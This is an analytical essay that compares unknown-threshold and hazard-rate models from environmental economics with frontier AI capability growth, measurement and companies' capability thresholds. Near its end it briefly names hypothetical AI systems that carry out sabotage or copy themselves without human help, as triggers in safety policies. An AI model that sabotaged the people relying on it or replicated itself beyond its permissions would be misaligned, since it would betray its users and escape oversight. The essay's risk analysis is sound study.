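# Dangerous AI capability levels and stock-threshold models of catastrophe: where the comparison holds and where it fails

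## How a stock-threshold model of catastrophe works

Stock-threshold models come from environmental economics. They describe a quantity that people profit from raising, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, and a catastrophe that follows if the quantity ever passes some unknown level. Economists use the models to work out how far a sensible decision-maker would raise the quantity, and in how many steps. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) picture its danger in much the same way. They think AI systems become more capable every year, and that somewhere above the present level is a capability that would let a system cause, or help someone cause, an irreparable disaster. If the two problems have the same structure, then fifty years of results about ice sheets, fisheries and groundwater apply to AI. Whether the problems match this closely is far from certain, and depends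 on a few assumptions that are easiest to see in the environmental cases.

### A hidden level

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017), an economics paper on shared natural resources, starts with the example of a freshwater reservoir. Several users draw water from it, and rain and snowmelt refill it each year. If the users ever let the water table fall too low, salt water seeps in and permanently spoils the reservoir. The geology is too complicated for anyone to say how low is too low. But the users know that salt water has not come in so far, so the amount they draw now must be safe. They have to decide whether to draw more and, if so, how much more and whether to increase the amount all at once or gradually.

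In the climate version, an ice sheet takes the place of the reservoir. Liski and Salanié (2026) use Greenland as an example in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. Enough warming would make the ice there melt dramatically faster, but nobody knows how much warming that would take.

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up through past actions and stays until something removes it. Carbon dioxide in the air is a stock; this year's emissions are a flow that adds to it. (Diekert's reservoir refills every year, so the quantity there is strictly a yearly rate of use, but the mathematics below still applies because it depends only on the highest level anyone has tried.) The *danger level* is the level of the stock above which the catastrophe happens. It is fixed but unknown. The decision-maker, whom economists call the planner, has only beliefs about it, expressed as a *prior distribution*, a function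 F(Q) that gives the probability that the danger level is at or below Q. The catastrophe is *irreversible*, meaning that lowering the stock afterwards does not undo it. For example, removing carbon dioxide from the air would not restore Greenland's lost ice, at least not on a timescale that matters to policy.

### Where the models came from

The idea of a hidden limit goes back at least to 1976, when the economist Murray Kemp posed the problem of how to eat a cake of unknown size. Liski and Salanié trace the formal approach to Kemp's paper. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) studied catastrophes that cut a society's consumption to zero. Some are temporary, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant. Others are permanent, as when a society unintentionally uses up a resource that has no substitute, which is the situation in Kemp's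 problem.

The economist Yacov Tsur and the physicist Amos Zemel then made models with a hidden limit a standard tool. *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) opens with the Tellico dam in Tennessee, which was almost complete in 1973 when a zoologist found a previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in the river behind it. In the paper's model, farms and factories divert water from a stream that also supports a fish population. The fish die out if the water falls below a critical level, which the planner doesn't know. The danger here lies below the limit rather than above it, but the reasoning is the same. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) applied it to greenhouse gases.

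A rival model, with very different implications for policy, uses a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A higher stock may raise that chance, but no level of the stock is entirely safe. A forest that got through last summer may still burn this summer, depending on the lightning. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, credit Cropper with introducing this kind of event. In an *unknown-threshold model*, the only uncertainty is where a fixed threshold lies, so a stock that has stood at some level without harm can stay there safely forever. Liski and Salanié point out that the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually with a hazard rate, whereas with an unknown threshold it is certain that the planner has avoided it so far. Diekert considers the hazard-rate model less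 realistic for most resources, because in it even a total halt to pollution or extraction only postpones the disaster.

### What a planner learns by surviving

Suppose the stock has reached level Q without causing a catastrophe, and the planner is considering raising it to a higher level Q′. How risky is the increase?

Before anyone had tried anything, the danger level could lie anywhere that the prior allowed. Survival at Q rules out every location up to Q. The locations that remain had a total probability of 1 − F(Q) under the prior, and the move is fatal if the danger level lies in the slice between Q and Q′, which had a probability of F(Q′) − F(Q). The risk is the slice as a share of what remains:

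risk of moving from Q to Q′ = (F(Q′) − F(Q)) / (1 − F(Q))

If the prior is uniform on 0 to 100, every level in that range is equally likely to be the danger level, so F(40) is 0.4 and F(50) is 0.5. The chance that the danger level lies between 40 and 50 is initially 10 percent. For a planner who has survived 40, it rises to 0.1 divided by 0.6, or 16.7 percent. Survival shows that the first forty units were safe, but it also makes the next ten look more dangerous, because the danger level must be somewhere in the range and the planner has ruled out two-fifths of the places where it could have been.

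Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, apply this rule to global temperature. In their main runs, the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere between the 2005 level of warming and 4.27°C. The risk of crossing it with a further 0.1°C of warming is therefore about 2.8 percent at the start and about 7.9 percent once the world has reached 3°C without crossing it.

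Diekert calls this kind of learning *affirmative*. The planner learns that a level already tried is safe, but not how near the danger level is. His example is a balloon. Someone who has blown up many balloons has a fair idea of when they burst, but the one in hand shows no sign of its own limit until it bursts. Diekert also assumes that the planner learns nothing just by waiting, reasoning that whatever could be learned from similar reservoirs elsewhere is already known.

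Under this rule, going from 40 to 50 carries the same total risk however the planner divides the journey, so going slowly does not make it safer. A move from 40 to 45 has a risk of 5/60, and a move from 45 to 50 has a risk of 5/55. The chance of surviving both is 55/60 times 50/55, or 50/60, which is the same as the chance of surviving a single jump from 40 to 50.

### One jump, then stop

Suppose the society now receives a yearly benefit equal to the stock, so a stock of 40 yields 40 a year. The danger level is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Each year's benefit arrives only after that year's move has proved safe, and a catastrophe ends all benefits permanently. The planner wants to maximize the expected benefit and starts from a stock of 40, which the society has survived.

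If the planner moves to Q′ and stays there, the society survives with probability (100 − Q′)/60 and then receives Q′ every year. The expected yearly benefit is therefore Q′(100 − Q′)/60, which is highest when Q′ is 50. The discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, doesn't affect the choice because it scales all the options alike. Staying at 40 yields 40 a year for certain. Moving to 50 yields 50 a year with probability 5/6, or 41.7 on average. Moving to 60 yields 60 a year with probability 2/3, which gives the same average as staying at 40 but carries a one-in-three risk of ruin.

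Another way to get the same answer is to look at one more unit of stock. At 40 it raises the benefit by 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and carries a risk of 1/60, or 1.7 percent. That's worth it. At 50 the gain and the risk are both 2 percent. At 60 they have changed places, and one more unit is a bad bet. Starting from other levels gives the following:

| Level already survived | Best level | Risk of the move | Expected yearly benefit | Benefit from staying |
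|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 37.5% | 31.3 | 20 |
| 40 | 50 | 16.7% | 41.7 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | none | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | none | 70 | 70 |

So the planner who starts at 40 moves once, to 50, and stays there if the society survives. A planner who starts at 50 or above never moves.

Diekert proves a general version of this. He mainly studies a reservoir with many users, but he also shows that a single owner experiments once or never. A planner who prefers to stay put this year will prefer it next year too, because the planner learns nothing by standing still and the problem is unchanged. A planner who wants to reach a higher level should go there at once, because the total risk is the same either way, as the balloon arithmetic showed, and going in stages only delays the higher benefit. In the example, stopping at 45 on the way to 50 gives an expected benefit of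 41.25 in the first year, compared with 41.67 for the direct jump, and every later year is identical. Diekert points to an older, related result in the theory of gambling, which is that in some circumstances a gambler does best to face the odds in as few rounds as possible.

The jump also shrinks as the safe level rises. In Diekert's words, "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn." A planner with a higher safe level has more to lose and less to gain from a further jump. The jump is 50 units from level 0, 30 from level 20, and 10 from level 40.

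The form of the policy (one jump, then stop) is more robust than the stopping point of 50. The planner in the example accepts a one-in-six chance of losing everything to raise the average benefit by about 4 percent, because the example treats a benefit of 50 as exactly 25 percent better than a benefit of 40. Many people would refuse that bet. If the planner values benefits by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the best stopping point falls to 33.3 and a society at 40 should not move. Diekert's worked case also uses a square root and a uniform prior, but its timing is slightly different, and it stops at about 34.5 when next year's benefits count 95 percent as much as this year's.

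Equally simple changes raise the stopping point. If the catastrophe leaves a benefit of 20 a year instead of zero, the stopping point rises to 60. It rises to 62.5 if the stock can't exceed 100 and there is a one-in-five chance that no danger level exists below that, and to 70 if the prior runs from 0 to 140. The advice is only as good as the guess about F, because the planner's experience up to 40 can't distinguish these priors, except that surviving to 40 was somewhat more likely under the more hopeful ones.

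### An interval of resting points

In the example, the planner is content to stay at any level from 50 upwards. Tsur and Zemel found this pattern in the 1990s, and it is probably the best-known result about unknown thresholds. Their problems are a little more complex. The planner would stop somewhere even without the threat of catastrophe, because pollution also does ordinary damage and water costs money to pump.

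A variant of the example shows what they found. Let the yearly benefit be Q − Q²/160. A larger stock now has a growing cost, and the benefit peaks at 80. With no danger level to fear, the planner would go to 80 from any starting point, up or down. With the uniform prior back in place, three things can happen:

- From below 40, the planner raises the stock to 40 and stops.
- From anywhere between 40 and 80, the planner leaves the stock alone.
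- From above 80, the planner brings the stock down to 80, since the extra stock does more harm than good even though it has proved safe.

Tsur and Zemel call the range from 40 to 80 an equilibrium interval. For greenhouse gases, staying at one level within it means emitting exactly as much as natural processes remove. Where a society ends up depends on where it began, which economists call hysteresis. Suppose two planners have the same beliefs and tastes, but one inherits a stock of 45 and the other a stock of 75. Both should keep the stock where it is. The second planner's predecessors were reckless to let it reach 75 and very lucky to avoid a catastrophe, but because the stock has already reached that level safely, lowering it would give up benefits without removing any risk.

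None of this holds in a hazard-rate model. Suppose again that the benefit equals the stock, and that the yearly chance of catastrophe is Q²/50,000, which is 3.2 percent at a stock of 40, 5 percent at 50, and 9.8 percent at 70. A planner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year then does best at 50, whatever the starting point. The planner at 70, who should stay there in the unknown-threshold model, should now come down to 50, because surviving a year at 70 does not make the next year any safer. Tsur and Zemel show that hazard-rate models in general have a single resting point. Here it is 50, and even there catastrophe is more likely than not within fourteen years.

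Hazard-rate models can also lead to seemingly perverse advice. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel explain why several studies of "doomsday" events, which destroy everything of value, recommend *more* pollution under threat. If the yearly chance of doom is the same whatever the planner does, it works exactly like a higher discount rate. The planner gives less weight to a future that is less likely to exist, and so emits more today. When pollution itself raises the chance of doom, the threat can either raise or lower the planner's chosen emissions. A planner who uses the wrong kind of model can therefore change emissions in the wrong direction, as well as by the wrong amount. They might hold the pollution stock steady when it should be reduced, or give up on avoiding a danger that was entirely avoidable.

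### When small steps are better

Diekert acknowledges that the once-or-never pattern is rare in practice. People have expanded their use of few real resources just once and then either ruined the resource or kept to the new level permanently. Two changes to the model bring back repeated expansion.

The simpler of the two is a limit on speed. Suppose the planner in the example can raise the stock by at most 4 units a year. The stock then rises from 40 to 44, then to 48 and finally to 50, with risks of 6.7, 7.1 and 3.8 percent at the three steps. It reaches the same level as before with the same total risk, but later. The planner moves in steps because of the limit, not out of caution.

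The other change, letting the damage grow with the overshoot, does give a reason for prudence. In the example a catastrophe leaves nothing, so it makes no difference how far the stock passed the danger level. If the damage grows with the overshoot, step size matters, because a jump of 10 units can overshoot by almost 10, whereas ten steps of 1 unit can never overshoot by more than 1. Small steps still don't lower the chance of a crossing, but they make it less damaging. Diekert compares this with a 1991 model by the economist Rafael Rob, in which firms build capacity for a market of unknown size. Building far too much is very expensive and building slightly too little several times is cheap, so the firms expand gradually. Diekert finds that small steps are better only if the damage rises steeply enough with the overshoot. Even then, the effect depends on patience. In his numerical case, an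 impatient owner covers most of the distance in the first step.

The climate work of Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, the most detailed application of the unknown-threshold model, has both features. They start from DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and the climate by the economist William Nordhaus, and add a danger level for temperature. In one set of runs, crossing it makes the climate more sensitive, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually brings 4, 5 or 6°C of warming instead of the standard 3°C in DICE. In another set, crossing it reduces the ability of oceans and forests to absorb carbon dioxide by 25, 50 or 75 percent. A planner who crosses at a high concentration of carbon dioxide is then much worse off than one who crosses at a low concentration. The planner also can't jump straight to a different concentration, because factories and power stations take years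 to build and replace.

Under the best policy in these runs, temperature rises for well over a century, and each year's rise tests whether the danger level lies within that small increment. Without any danger level, warming on the best path peaks at 3.3°C in 2187. With one, the 2012 version of the study has warming peak at between 2.8 and 3.2°C, depending on what crossing it would do. The best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to as much as $14. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), the published article, reports that the danger level lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. All these paths show how a planner behaves as long as warming happens not to cross the danger level. They also depend heavily on the prior, as in the simple example. When the highest possible danger level is 3°C instead of 4.27°C, and the consequences are at their most severe, warming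 peaks just above 2.5°C.

Lemoine and Traeger also ran a version in which temperature responds immediately to the carbon dioxide in the air. In that version the interval of resting points reappears, and the planner lets the temperature rise to a certain level and then holds it there for most of a century, at the edge of what has proved safe. In the full version, warming lags behind carbon dioxide, so temperature keeps rising after the concentration stops rising. By the time temperature stops rising, the concentration is already falling, and the planner would have to let emissions go up again to hold the temperature level. This is rarely worth doing, so the planner seldom stays at the edge of the safe region.

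### From carbon to capability

An AI system's *capability* is what it can do when someone uses it competently, such as write software, find security holes, or plan a laboratory experiment. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train the system. Compute is far easier to measure than capability, so people often use it as a stand-in. It is an imperfect one because *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute produces, rises as methods improve. A *capability evaluation* is a test that developers or outside experts use to try to find out whether a system has a dangerous ability before that ability does harm. For example, they might have the system try to break into a practice computer network. The *capability frontier* is the capability of the most capable system in existence.

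The danger level is different from the thresholds that companies and legislators set. A *policy threshold* is a level of capability or compute, written into a company's safety framework or a law, at which extra safeguards or duties begin. People choose a policy threshold and can change it, so it may be well below or well above the danger level, which nobody chooses.

Put the capability frontier in the place of the stock, and the small example turns into advice about AI. Say the frontier stands at 40 today. The world has survived 40, so 40 is safe for good. Developers should make a single jump to 50, at a risk of one in six, and never go any further. For that advice to be right, five things have to be true of AI:

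1. Capability is a single stock, which past work builds up and which stays where it is when the work stops.
2. There is one sharp danger level, and it does not move.
3. One planner decides how high the stock goes.
4. If the stock crosses the danger level, the planner sees it at once.
5. Nothing gives any warning before the crossing.

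## Whether AI capability accumulates like a stock

Carbon dioxide is close to an ideal stock. Its concentration in the air is a single number, and one ton has the same effect as any other. It follows a simple *law of motion*, a rule that gives next year's level from this year's level and what people do in between. Next year's level is this year's plus emissions, minus what the oceans and forests absorb. The gas also persists after emissions stop. To treat AI capability the same way, a planner needs a single number for it, a law of motion, and evidence that it persists. Economists have written down laws of motion for AI capability, but it is much harder to say what number measures it.

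### Capability as a sum of past effort

The simplest law is the one that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use to study when two competing AI firms would hold back. Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its starting level plus the sum of all the speeds it has chosen since:

A(t) = A(0) + ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds

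The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. If racing adds 4 units a year, in the units of the earlier example, a firm at 40 reaches 50 after two and a half years of racing, or five years at half speed. If it pauses at 45, it stays there until it resumes.

This is the kind of stock that the threshold models need, but the formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that two years at half speed add as much capability as one year at full speed, and that going from 90 to 94 takes the same work as going from 40 to 44. Speed is never negative, so capability never falls. Speed also has a maximum, so capability never jumps and a firm can stop exactly where it wants to. Luck and a rival's discoveries have no effect on a firm's capability.

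The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops some of these assumptions:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (a model that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (a model that surpasses human scientists in every field), and dF/dt is how fast it rises. K is installed computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. The exponent ε is 1/2, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is AI's contribution to AI research, which is ten times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If half the compute goes to research, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's progress.

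Under this law, progress is no longer a simple sum of effort. A lab that halves its research share from the start finishes after 22.1 months, not 36, because it does more of the work later, when it has more chips. For the same reason, a six-month pause at the beginning would delay the finish by only about 2.4 months.

Capability still stays constant during a pause, as a stock would. But chips keep arriving, so the speed at which the lab could resume doubles with each year of pause. In the simple example, a planner who stops at 50 has nothing more to do, but under Gan's law the planner must keep everyone at 50 while going further gets easier and easier.

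### What the number could be

*Training compute* is the easiest candidate to count. The size of the largest training run so far can only go up, which suits the stock model. Its main fault is that it misses continuing gains in algorithmic efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured part of these gains by training small models on the public datasets and public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made compute 12 times as effective and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as effective. Training compute also leaves out what people spend on running a model afterwards. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has only been possible with costlier models.

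Another candidate is *pretraining loss*, which has had a lot of attention since OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that all developers should track this number (perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the accompanying proposal. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The proposal treats falling loss much like a rising stock.

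But pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A planner who used loss as the stock would have wrongly concluded that very little capability had built up in that time. Losses from different families of models are also hard to compare, because developers use different data and split text into tokens differently.

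*Benchmark indices* come closer to what people ordinarily mean by capability. A widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from different benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build such an index from mathematics tests. Each model has one hidden ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Epoch AI fits these values to the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

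An index can only measure what its tests score. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark.

The estimated risk also depends on the units used to measure capability. Suppose that every 10 points in the running example double the length of the tasks a system can complete, from 1 hour at level 0 to 16 hours at 40, 32 hours at 50 and 1,024 hours at 100. A planner who thinks that every *point* up to 100 is equally likely to be the danger level puts the risk of moving from 40 to 50 at one in six, as before. A planner who thinks that every *hour* up to 1,024 is equally likely puts it at 16/1,008, or 1.6 percent. With the same benefits, the second planner would go on to about 74 instead of stopping at 50. The planners disagree even though they have the same evidence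 and would both say that they have no idea where the danger level is.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI makes this choice when it takes the logarithm of the time horizon, because progress then looks roughly like a straight line. That is a good reason to draw the graph that way, but it doesn't show that the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere along the line. The level of the time horizon is also much less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that is about 12 points, which is more than the whole recommended jump.

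*Published knowledge* probably behaves the most like a stock, since people rarely forget a useful method once it is public. Nobody has a good unit for it, though Patel and Han's measure, the compute that a new method saves, is a reasonable start. That measure leaves out methods that labs keep secret, and developers still need chips to train a model with the methods they know.

The last candidate is *models in use*, which measures what the world is exposed to but misses models that exist only inside a lab. It does not necessarily rise when capability does because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a better model does not automatically get broader permissions or more influence over the world.

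### One number for many abilities

Tons of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, but equal gains in AI capability can consist of very different abilities. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Joshua Gans (2026) illustrates this unevenness with a bridge. The pylons are the tasks a model has mastered, and longer planks between them sag more. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But the long spans make up 80 percent of the bridge's length, so someone crossing it experiences an average span of 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the longer ones would still make up 80 percent of the length. In Gans's model, scaling makes AI better on average but leaves it just as uneven.

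Gans focuses on an AI model's weak spots, which hurt people who rely on it, but its strong spots matter more for catastrophe. Suppose the index is the average of two skills, network intrusion and essay writing, and only intrusion is dangerous. The world has survived a system that scores 40 on both. The next system scores 60 on intrusion and 20 on essays. Its index is still 40, so its risk under the stock model is zero. But if the danger level for intrusion is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100, the true risk is 20/60, or one in three.

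This undermines the rule that a level already survived is safe, which nearly every result in the simple model depends on. Evidence suggests that real progress is uneven enough for this to matter. Epoch AI found clear acceleration in three of four measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. Even the general indices give different results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that this is because Anthropic's internal index contains more coding tasks and more tasks that a model carries out on its own, while Epoch AI's is driven more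 by progress in mathematics.

A planner could respond by keeping a separate stock for each dangerous skill. If a system with 40 in network intrusion and 40 in biology causes no catastrophe, then any system at or below 40 in both is safe, assuming that more skill never makes a system safer. This weaker version of the model requires the planner to know in advance which skills are dangerous, and it can't show whether a system that scores 41 in one and 10 in the other is safe. Some economists have also added a stock of safety knowledge. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), this stock builds up alongside capability, using the same compute, and lowers the chance of catastrophe.

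### Steady trends and sudden jumps

A planner can stop at 50 only if capability doesn't jump from 45 to 60. The best systems on record have mostly improved in small steps. In Epoch AI's listed scores, the record rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, in five steps of no more than 2.8 points each. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

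Individual developers progress much less smoothly than the frontier does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an index score of 53 for the new model, up 23 points from Google's previous model outside the lighter Flash series. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so the gain only brought Google level with the best. The frontier looks smooth partly because several companies take turns advancing it. If one company were far ahead of the rest, the frontier would jump whenever that company did.

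The rate of progress can also change abruptly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 than before, around the time when models trained to reason at length appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) splits the trend by company and finds that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic did the same in late 2025. This suggests that one technique reached the two companies at different times. If so, each company sped up only once, and Anthropic's later speedup does not show that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

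Pretraining loss shows the sharpest break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement; he doubts this himself, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

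gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary research arrived in its models all at once. The author doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks it is the explanation to beat. If it is right, something *was* accumulating steadily throughout, namely knowledge of how to train better models, and the measured loss simply didn't reflect it until OpenAI put the knowledge to use. A planner who watched the loss would have seen two calm years and then a jump, much as a reservoir manager might if the water gauge stuck.

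Other measures show no such break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. So whether capability jumped this year depends on which measure the planner treats as the stock.

### Choosing effort and getting capability

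The planner in the simple example chooses a level, but an AI developer chooses how much compute, data and work to put into a training run and finds out afterwards how capable the result is. This is partly predictable. Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. It is harder to predict what a given loss means in practice. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

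Suppose each attempt to raise the stock produces either half or one and a half times the intended gain, with equal probability. A planner at 40 who gets only one attempt should now aim for 48 instead of 50, and the result will be 44 or 52. A planner who survives at 52 should stop, but one who lands at 44 has a reason to try again, aiming for just under 49. If a second attempt is possible, the first should aim below 48. In the original example, going in stages had no advantage because the total risk of reaching 50 was the same either way. Here, stages help the planner avoid overshooting, as long as someone measures each new system before the next attempt.

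*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a related economic problem, in which a manager extracts a resource whose reserves also rise and fall at random, as a reservoir's do with the weather. The system tips if the reserves ever fall to an unknown threshold. In earlier models, the only uncertainty was where the tipping point lay.

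The manager of the reserves needs to track two numbers, the current level and the lowest level so far. While the reserves are above their previous low, there is no immediate danger and nothing to learn about where the tipping point is. At a new low, the best policy may be to let the reserves recover, or to take a large amount at once and then be careful. In some cases there is no best policy. The manager would like to take a large amount at once, but only if that wouldn't cross the tipping point, so it is better to extract extremely fast while watching for it.

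The manager's reserves can sink by chance to a dangerous new low even if nobody extracts anything, whereas the uncertainty about a new AI system comes mostly from the decision to train it. A developer who stops training avoids most of that uncertainty. Some remains because people can make an existing model more capable long after training stops, by giving it better tools, more memory or a better way of working with other models. For AI, the extreme to track is the highest level reached rather than the lowest, and the current level usually matches it unless someone takes the best system away.

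### What can be taken back

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. For 19 days, the most capable AI available to Anthropic's customers was less capable than before. The capability frontier did not fall, because the models still existed.

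A developer can fully withdraw a model only while it controls the *weights*, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model on their own machines, so an order to the developer won't remove every copy. Developers who publish weights therefore have to assess the risks beforehand. OpenAI, for instance, tested a version of its downloadable gpt-oss models that it had tuned for the worst case before releasing the models. Methods are even harder to withdraw. A lab could delete every copy of an unreleased model, but if its staff remember how they made it, they could make another, probably at lower cost.

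Reversibility doesn't matter in the simple unknown-threshold model. A planner who has survived a stock of 50 knows that 50 is safe, so being unable to go back down adds no risk. By the same logic, restoring Anthropic's models on July 1 added no risk, because the world had already survived them. But reversibility matters a great deal if the danger works like a hazard rate, with some chance of disaster every year. In the earlier hazard-rate example, the yearly risk was 9.8 percent at a stock of 70 and 5 percent at 50. Reducing the stock from 70 to 50 therefore raises the chance of surviving the next ten years from about 36 percent to 60 percent. A planner who has released the weights at 70 can't make that reduction.

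In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability above a safe level continues to create risk during a pause, and firms can reduce that risk only by waiting for safety to catch up. Since nobody knows which kind of danger AI poses, the ability to go back to a lower capability level is worth keeping, even if it has no value in the simple model.

How much of that ability remains depends on which part of AI capability one means:

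| Part of AI capability | Does it build up? | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and data | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Almost nothing, once people have copies |
| Unreleased weights | Yes | Deleting every copy |
| Chips and data centers | Yes | Wear, or switching them off |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Only while the developer allows it | Withdrawing the model |
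| Computing power spent on each task | No, users pay for it each time | Spending less |

The first two rows behave even more like a stock than carbon dioxide does, since natural processes slowly remove carbon dioxide but nothing removes a published method. The last two are closer to flows, and a government can cut them within days. Frontier capability builds up and rarely falls, so it is fair to call it a stock. But no single number measures it well enough for a planner to conclude that a level is safe because the world has already survived it.

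## Whether there is a sharp level at which AI becomes dangerous

Suppose the danger level in the running example is 50. A society is perfectly safe at 49 and has lost everything at 51. The planner is sure that such a level exists but doesn't know where it is. The many thresholds that leading AI companies have published don't establish that AI has such a level, though they make it easy to assume so. They are policy thresholds, which a company can set whether or not a matching danger level exists.

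OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra illustrates the difference. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels. The company tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules, and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the level. Reaching the policy threshold changed how the company behaved, but it was not a catastrophe and revealed little about how far away one might be. Because the company acted as soon as it could no longer *rule out* the Critical level, its line in practice was somewhat lower than the written one.

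Companies also change their thresholds, though the level at which AI becomes dangerous, if there is one, presumably doesn't change when they do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) lists its changes since 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help with a checkpoint that prompts more testing, after deciding that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for stronger safeguards. So far in 2026, it has revised its threshold for novel weapons once and its threshold for automated research twice.

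### What the companies' thresholds describe

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. It defines capability thresholds as the levels at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. This definition combines a claim about where severe risk begins with a rule about when developers must add safeguards, and the companies differ in how much they emphasize each.

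Anthropic has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. An AI system reaches the third if people rely on it heavily, give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, without making it more capable. The fourth is for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

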